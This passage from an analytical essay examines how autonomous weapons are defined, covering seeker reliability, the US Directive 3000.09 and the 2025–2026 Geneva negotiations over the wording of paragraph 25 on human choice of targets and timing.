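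Supporters can answer that older seekers were more likely to pick the wrong target. A tanker and a destroyer may return similar radar echoes but look quite different in a camera image. In Becker's model of a missile attack, the seeker had a 40 percent chance of locking on to each escort it checked. At that rate, a seeker that checked four merchant ships before reaching its target would pass all four without locking on only 13 percent of the time. With an error rate of 1 percent, it would pass them 96 percent of the time. Kramer also reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to carry recognition systems, because a shell falls without any check on what it will hit.

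The case for adding machine recognition is strong when people would fire the weapon anyway. A missile that must match both the chosen position and the image of a warship is less likely to hit a tanker than one that follows the largest radar echo. The case is weaker if the better sensor leads commanders to send weapons where they would not have sent the old ones. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per vehicle examined can still make more in total if it examines many more vehicles.

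The calculation for the merchant ships also assumes that mistakes are independent. Copies of the same network share the same weaknesses, so if one drone mistakes a certain model of ambulance for a rocket launcher, a thousand drones with the same software probably will too. When a human crew makes such a mistake, other crews do not automatically repeat it.

### The tests that would settle it

A useful trial would present the same scenes to a learned recogniser, an older seeker and human pilots, and record how often each attacked each kind of object. Testers should report results separately for different distances, angles and weather, because success in daylight would not establish success in fog. The scenes should include decoys, damaged vehicles and civilian objects that were absent from the training pictures. Testers would also need to remove the assigned target and record what the weapon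 did next. Ruling out a mistake rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 scenes without an error.

Almost nothing of this kind is public. Weiss told C4ISRNET that flight tests had "proven the robustness" of the SPICE-250's recognition, but gave no figures. He said recognition becomes more reliable as the training data becomes more representative of the real target, but an enemy will try to use paint and netting to make its targets look different from that data. Borsari cites a score of 65 percent, now several years old, for the best object-detection model of the time on a popular benchmark. That score, called mean average precision, combines several measures of how well a program finds and labels objects, so it does not mean that a weapon would hit the wrong thing 35 percent of the time.

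Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. They complained that public data revealed too little about how operators control these weapons. They want states to release more technical detail and to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it could make targeting less predictable and harder to explain. Good test results would weaken the objection about predictability by showing how often a weapon makes errors under known conditions. They would do less to answer the objection about explanation, since a network can have a very low error rate without anyone being able to explain why it identified a particular truck as a target.

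## Where states have drawn the line

A SPICE-250 is the same bomb whether or not its users let it attack a secondary target. A government that writes a rule on autonomous weapons therefore has to choose whether the rule will depend on what the weapon can do, what people intend it to do, or what a crew has told it to hit in a particular attack. The United States based its policy mainly on intention. In Geneva, 128 states settled in September 2026 on a description based on capability, with an exception for attacks in which people have chosen the target.

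### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Sari still cites the revised version in 2026. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in a 2024 United States submission to the UN, matches the 2012 one except that it refers to "an operator" instead of a "human operator". This changed little because, as Sari notes, the directive defines an operator as a person.

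Both versions of the directive class fire-and-forget munitions and munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, meaning that they are intended to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. This classification applies only if crews rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the selected targets will be the only ones within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The policy matches Scharre's example of the fighter pilot's shot because he led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. Horowitz later worked on the revision at the Pentagon. Their articles and the directive are therefore not independent support for the same distinction.

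The condition is sensible, but it sets no minimum probability and no limit on how long the weapon may fly. A crew can do everything possible to raise the probability and still face poor odds, as in Becker's model when the attacker barely knows where the carrier is. The directive also lists when to fire among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, provided that an operator has selected the target. The United States had thus settled in its 2012 policy a question that divided the Geneva talks in 2026.

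For years the United States saw no need for a similar definition in Geneva, since the law of war applies to every weapon regardless of its name. In its 2024 submission, it explained that it had changed its position because governments were reaching different conclusions about what to do, partly as a result of considering different weapons.

In a working paper of September 2025, the United States argued that the Geneva definition should also exclude fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch weapons. In a passage that Sari quotes, it said that operators "generally" fire such weapons when they anticipate that the seeker will lock on to the intended target. This is probably true of normal practice, but a definition also has to cover crews that depart from it. The Geneva group moved towards excluding only the attacks in which a crew actually chose the target, rather than a whole type of weapon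 because crews generally do.

### From target parameters to specific targets

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The definition was among the hardest parts. According to the Lieber Institute article, the group dropped the verb "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, and also argued over whether a weapon had to perform all the listed functions or only some.

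The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology that work together as a single system and can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no operator steps in to do any of this. The fact that an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)" does not by itself exclude a system from the definition.

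Harpy clearly falls within this wording, because its crew sets an area and a library of signals and the weapon finds the radar. An anti-ship missile is harder to classify. Its crew sets parameters, namely an expected position and a search pattern, but also has a particular ship in mind. The December text made no provision for that difference, but left room to add one later by allowing for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The states had agreed to the text only provisionally.

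The chair's next version, dated 5 June 2026, drew on proposals from a session in March and supplied the missing provision. It contains two sentences on human choice that pull in opposite directions:

- If people determine a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such targets, the system stays within the definition.
- If the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets, the system falls outside it.

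The first sentence covers an order to hit any hostile radar in a valley, and the second covers an order to hit a particular bridge. Scharre and Horowitz had proposed the same distinction in 2015, and Sari urged the group to keep it.

In July the chair put this text into the group's draft final report, where the definition became paragraph 25. The ICRC called it "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it, because every later provision depended on it. The few disputed words matter because the draft's prohibitions and precautions apply only to lethal autonomous weapon systems. If a weapon falls outside paragraph 25, none of them apply to it, although the ordinary law of war still does.

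### A specific group, or a group of specific targets

The group met for its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed only one change to the paragraph, replacing "group of targets" with "specific group of targets". He called the change a matter of style, according to the automatic transcript of the first morning (United Nations, 2026). He had deliberately avoided "group of specific targets" because it would treat the members of the group as individual targets and make the word "group" pointless.

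According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh favoured the wording he had avoided, "group of specific targets", and New Zealand thought it might make the text clearer. Panama and New Zealand both credited the ICRC with the idea. Bangladesh argued that human control should extend to each thing that force may be used against, and that if only the group had to be specific, a weapon might pick out individual targets within some broader category. Spain and South Korea thought a second "specific" added little.

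The order of the words makes a practical difference to sensor-fuzed munitions. If a gun crew identifies a column of thirty vehicles as hostile and fires BONUS at it without examining each vehicle, the chair's wording leaves the shell outside the definition because the column is a specific group. Bangladesh's reading would include the shell, because nobody determined which two vehicles the submunitions would strike. Under that reading, the governments that had exempted such shells from the ban on cluster munitions had approved an autonomous weapon, though some of them may not have realized it.

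Norway accepted the idea of a group but read it narrowly. It said the exclusion covers two situations (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 1 September). In the first, the operator has determined a single, highly individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate. In the second, the operator has determined a single group whose members belong together because they are in the same place at the same time, such as one convoy of tanks on one road, and need not have singled out each tank. Norway did not consider a shared characteristic enough, so "enemy combatants" would not count as a specific group.

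Norway then concluded that a weapon stays within the definition if an operator specifies three particular combatants in different parts of the battlefield, because the three are neither one target nor one group.

The great merit of this reading is that it stops a commander from calling every tank in a province a group. It deals less well with the three combatants. The weapon sent against them counts as autonomous even though a person has considered each of them, while the weapon sent against the convoy does not, even though nobody may have considered any individual tank. This is the wrong way round if the point of the exclusion is that people have chosen the targets. It makes more sense if the point is to limit how far the weapon may travel and how many scenes people have to assess before launch. Norway's reading combines a test of human choice with a limit on area.

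### Whether people must also determine the moment

The same tension caused the main dispute of the week. Brazil, supported by several other states, objected that the exclusion ignored time. According to Panama, Brazil wanted the text to refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack as well as the target. Germany thought this might reassure governments that feared the definition would be too narrow if it left out fire-and-forget weapons.

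Ireland made the case most directly. It called the exclusion a loophole that might let problematic weapons through, because the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Ireland drew an unusual conclusion from this familiar argument about the time lag. It argued that a long lag, besides making a weapon riskier, could bring it within the definition of an autonomous weapon even if a person had chosen the target.

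On the evening of the first day, the delegates received a new draft from the chair. It excluded a system from the definition only if people determined both the target and the moment of engagement. By the next morning, the delegates were discussing several alternatives. The last column of the table gives the probable effect of each.

| What people must do, besides determining the target | Proposed by | Other support | Probable effect |
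|---|---|---|---|
| Determine the moment of engagement | The chair, after Brazil's proposal | Little by the second morning | Could bring in many homing missiles |
| Determine the circumstances of engagement | United Kingdom | Norway, Denmark, Canada, South Africa; Germany leaned towards it | Depends on how much detail "circumstances" requires |
| Determine the timing of the attack | United States | Japan; Canada could accept it | A commander might satisfy it by setting a period of hours |
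| Take the anticipated circumstances into account | Singapore | South Korea | Adds little to what the law already requires |
| Nothing, though the moment may be considered where relevant | China | None recorded that morning | No fixed condition |
| Nothing | Israel | China, if no compromise emerged | Leaves the June exclusion as it was |

Israel argued that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon acts on that decision. Once the people responsible for the attack have determined a specific target, it reasoned, they have made the critical judgment, and the weapon's later timing does not change that. Israel also thought the word "circumstances" would need some qualification to keep it from becoming too broad.

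Japan had difficulty with the word "moment" because it might demand technically impossible precision and because it is unclear what counts as the engagement. Lawyers disagree over when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and a rule about the moment of engagement would raise the same disagreement. Singapore made a similar point about circumstances. An operator can set limits on a mission but cannot determine the weather or the enemy's actions and can only anticipate them.

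Singapore's correction is accurate, but it leaves the condition with little effect. The rules on precautions and proportionality already require an attacker to take the expected circumstances into account, so any lawful attack on a chosen target would meet Singapore's test. The exclusion would then cover almost the same weapons as it did without the addition. The American wording has a different gap, because a commander who orders an attack for some time between six in the morning and noon has arguably determined its timing, even though the weapon has six hours to act.

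### Mines from the First World War

China pointed out that since the First World War, armed forces have had weapons triggered by something other than the operator, who therefore cannot know beforehand when they will act. It argued that if a weapon counted as autonomous unless a person determined the moment of engagement, the definition would cover many weapons that nobody regards as autonomous. China said India had made the same point.

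The history is right, and if anything China dated it too late, because the 1907 treaty already regulated contact mines. But mines are a poor example here. The disputed phrase added a condition to the exclusion, which requires people to have determined a specific target. The people who lay a mine usually haven't determined which ship or vehicle will set it off, so the exclusion wouldn't cover it with or without the phrase. Whether a mine is autonomous depends on the opening of the paragraph, particularly on whether a device that merely reacts to contact counts as identifying and selecting anything.

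A missile fired at a known ship would have been a better example for China. On its first test flight, the anti-ship Tomahawk searched for about 22 minutes. The crew had chosen the ship but could not have determined when the missile would strike to within less than 22 minutes. Read strictly, the chair's draft would have classified that missile as an autonomous weapon because the ship moved.

Belgium had the opposite fear, that the new phrase would exclude autonomous weapons as soon as a human had settled both the target and the circumstances of the engagement in advance. This is a fair objection to having the exclusion at all, but it seems mistaken as an objection to the new phrase. The June text already excluded a weapon once people had determined the specific target, and adding a second condition makes the exclusion harder to meet.

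### One known radar

The dispute is easiest to judge in a case where people have chosen the target but not the time of the attack. Suppose a crew knows of a single enemy radar, switched off, on a hill. It programs a loitering munition to circle nearby and attack only that radar if it transmits in the next two and a half hours. The radar starts transmitting after two hours, but by then several families fleeing the fighting have stopped beside it.

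The weapon is not autonomous on Israel's view, because people chose that radar, but Ireland's view implies that it should fall within the definition, because those people's information about the hill is two hours old. Israel seems right about selection, because the munition had only one object to attack, like a missile flying to a bridge. Ireland's reason would apply almost as well to a Tomahawk that takes nearly two hours to reach fixed coordinates, and few people would call that missile autonomous because of its range.

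But Ireland is right about the danger to the families, and classification determines whether the draft's precautions apply. The December text, for instance, called on states to limit a lethal autonomous weapon system's types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, and to be able to deactivate it in time or have it disable itself. All of these precautions would be useful on the hill, but none applies if the exclusion covers the munition. New Zealand saw this problem and asked that the exclusion not imply an exemption from otherwise relevant safeguards.

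Japan, crediting Singapore and India, noted that later paragraphs already dealt with circumstances. That is a good answer only for weapons within the definition. The drafters could have avoided the dilemma by applying the limits on time and area to any weapon that acts long after the last human decision, whether or not it selects its target. But their mandate covered only lethal autonomous weapon systems, so a government worried about long delays had to raise them as part of the definition.

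### The text of 4 September

Paragraph 25 remained unsettled almost to the end. When the chair introduced a revised report on 3 September, he asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25 because he was still working on it (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 3 September). He had also removed another paragraph that many states regarded as important. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph's subject included manufacture. The December draft had called on states not to make, acquire or transfer systems that cannot be used lawfully.

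On the evening of 4 September, before the group adopted the definition, the chair stated for the record what it meant. Three points in the United Nations transcript are relevant to the older weapons.

The first concerns capability. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so it covers systems based on what they can do, not on their purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. The Geneva text differs here from the American directive, which relies on intention. A missile that can search for a ship by itself, like the one whose American label Gubrud disputed, fits the opening description and is left out only if the exclusion applies.

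He then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category of targets does not exclude a weapon from the definition if the system itself determines what to identify, select and engage within that category. He did not repeat Norway's requirement that the members of the group be in one place, though his example of a formation suggests it.

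Finally, whether a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system does not depend on the effects of a particular attack. Some states wanted to add the words "with lethal force", but others feared that this would exclude weapons aimed at equipment. The chair recorded that a system with the described capability counts whenever anyone uses it. A Harpy that destroys an unattended radar and kills nobody therefore still counts if it selected the radar.

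The chair's explanation of the exclusion is based entirely on who determined the targets. It contains nothing about the timing or circumstances of the engagement, so it does not settle the case of the silent radar in favour of Brazil or Ireland.

Because the exclusion depends on whether people have determined the target of a particular attack, a weapon capable of selecting targets could count as autonomous in one attack and not in another. A Harpy could count when its crew sends it to look for any hostile radar, but not when the crew assigns it a single one. A SPICE-250 set to hit one launcher or, failing that, any launcher would presumably count, because the fallback lets the bomb select a target within a category. Judging each attack separately fits the way crews use these weapons, but it will be inconvenient for officials who have to review a weapon before anyone has set its instructions,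 and for outsiders, who can inspect a weapon but can rarely see those instructions.

The meeting then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets talks run past a deadline without formally missing it. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on EJIL: Talk!, dates the adoption to 4 September, while *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, says the states agreed on Saturday, 5 September.

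### What the agreed text gives each view

Those who see autonomous selection as the continuation of an old practice secured an exclusion for most of the older weapons. The definition doesn't cover a homing torpedo fired at a ship, a cruise missile on its way to a bridge or a sensor-fuzed shell fired at a known column, if people determined the target or the group. Crews therefore don't have to approve each submunition, and governments can keep artillery without being inconsistent.

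Excluding these weapons from the definition of autonomous weapon systems weakens the argument from precedent. If they are excluded because a person chose the target, their long use does not show that states have accepted autonomous weapon systems. A government can hardly exclude its missiles from the definition and then cite them as proof that it has fielded autonomous weapons for eighty years. The remaining precedents are the few weapons within the definition, such as Harpy and CAPTOR, along with air defences in automatic mode.

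People who think that choosing the particular target is a difference in kind got the boundary they wanted, in nearly their own terms. Choosing a category is not enough. But the boundary defines which weapons the text covers without prohibiting them. Sri Lanka, which supported the definition, called it neutral about what the weapons attack and asked for a separate ban on systems that target people. The Holy See also wanted a prohibition.

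The record on limits on time, area and target type is mixed. The December draft contains versions of nearly all the limits that the ICRC proposed, but it gives no figures and says only that states "should" apply them. When states tried to put time into the definition, they produced five competing formulas within a day. They could not agree on whether time belongs in the definition, and would probably have found it even harder to agree on a number of minutes.

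All of these gains are provisional. The chair called paragraph 25 a working characterization, and Türkiye recorded its view that the paragraph is descriptive and open to revision. Türkiye also stated that the report creates no new legal obligations, that references to control do not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Other governments can therefore cite the paragraph as evidence of a shared description, but they would have difficulty using it to show that states agreed on a rule.

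### The Review Conference of November 2026

In its report, the group recommended that the convention's review conference, held every five years, endorse the elements of the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The chair described these recommendations to a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption.

Governments at that meeting already disagreed about the second point. Austria said the result fell well below its expectations because a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. It still wanted states to use the text as the basis for negotiating a protocol, and thought another round of discussion without that aim would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, believed these weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide what form human control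 should take.

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats at the conference, held from 16 to 20 November, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), states that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and that the conference left it to the group to recommend whether the document should be binding. If the group continues to adopt its reports by consensus, any member can block that recommendation.
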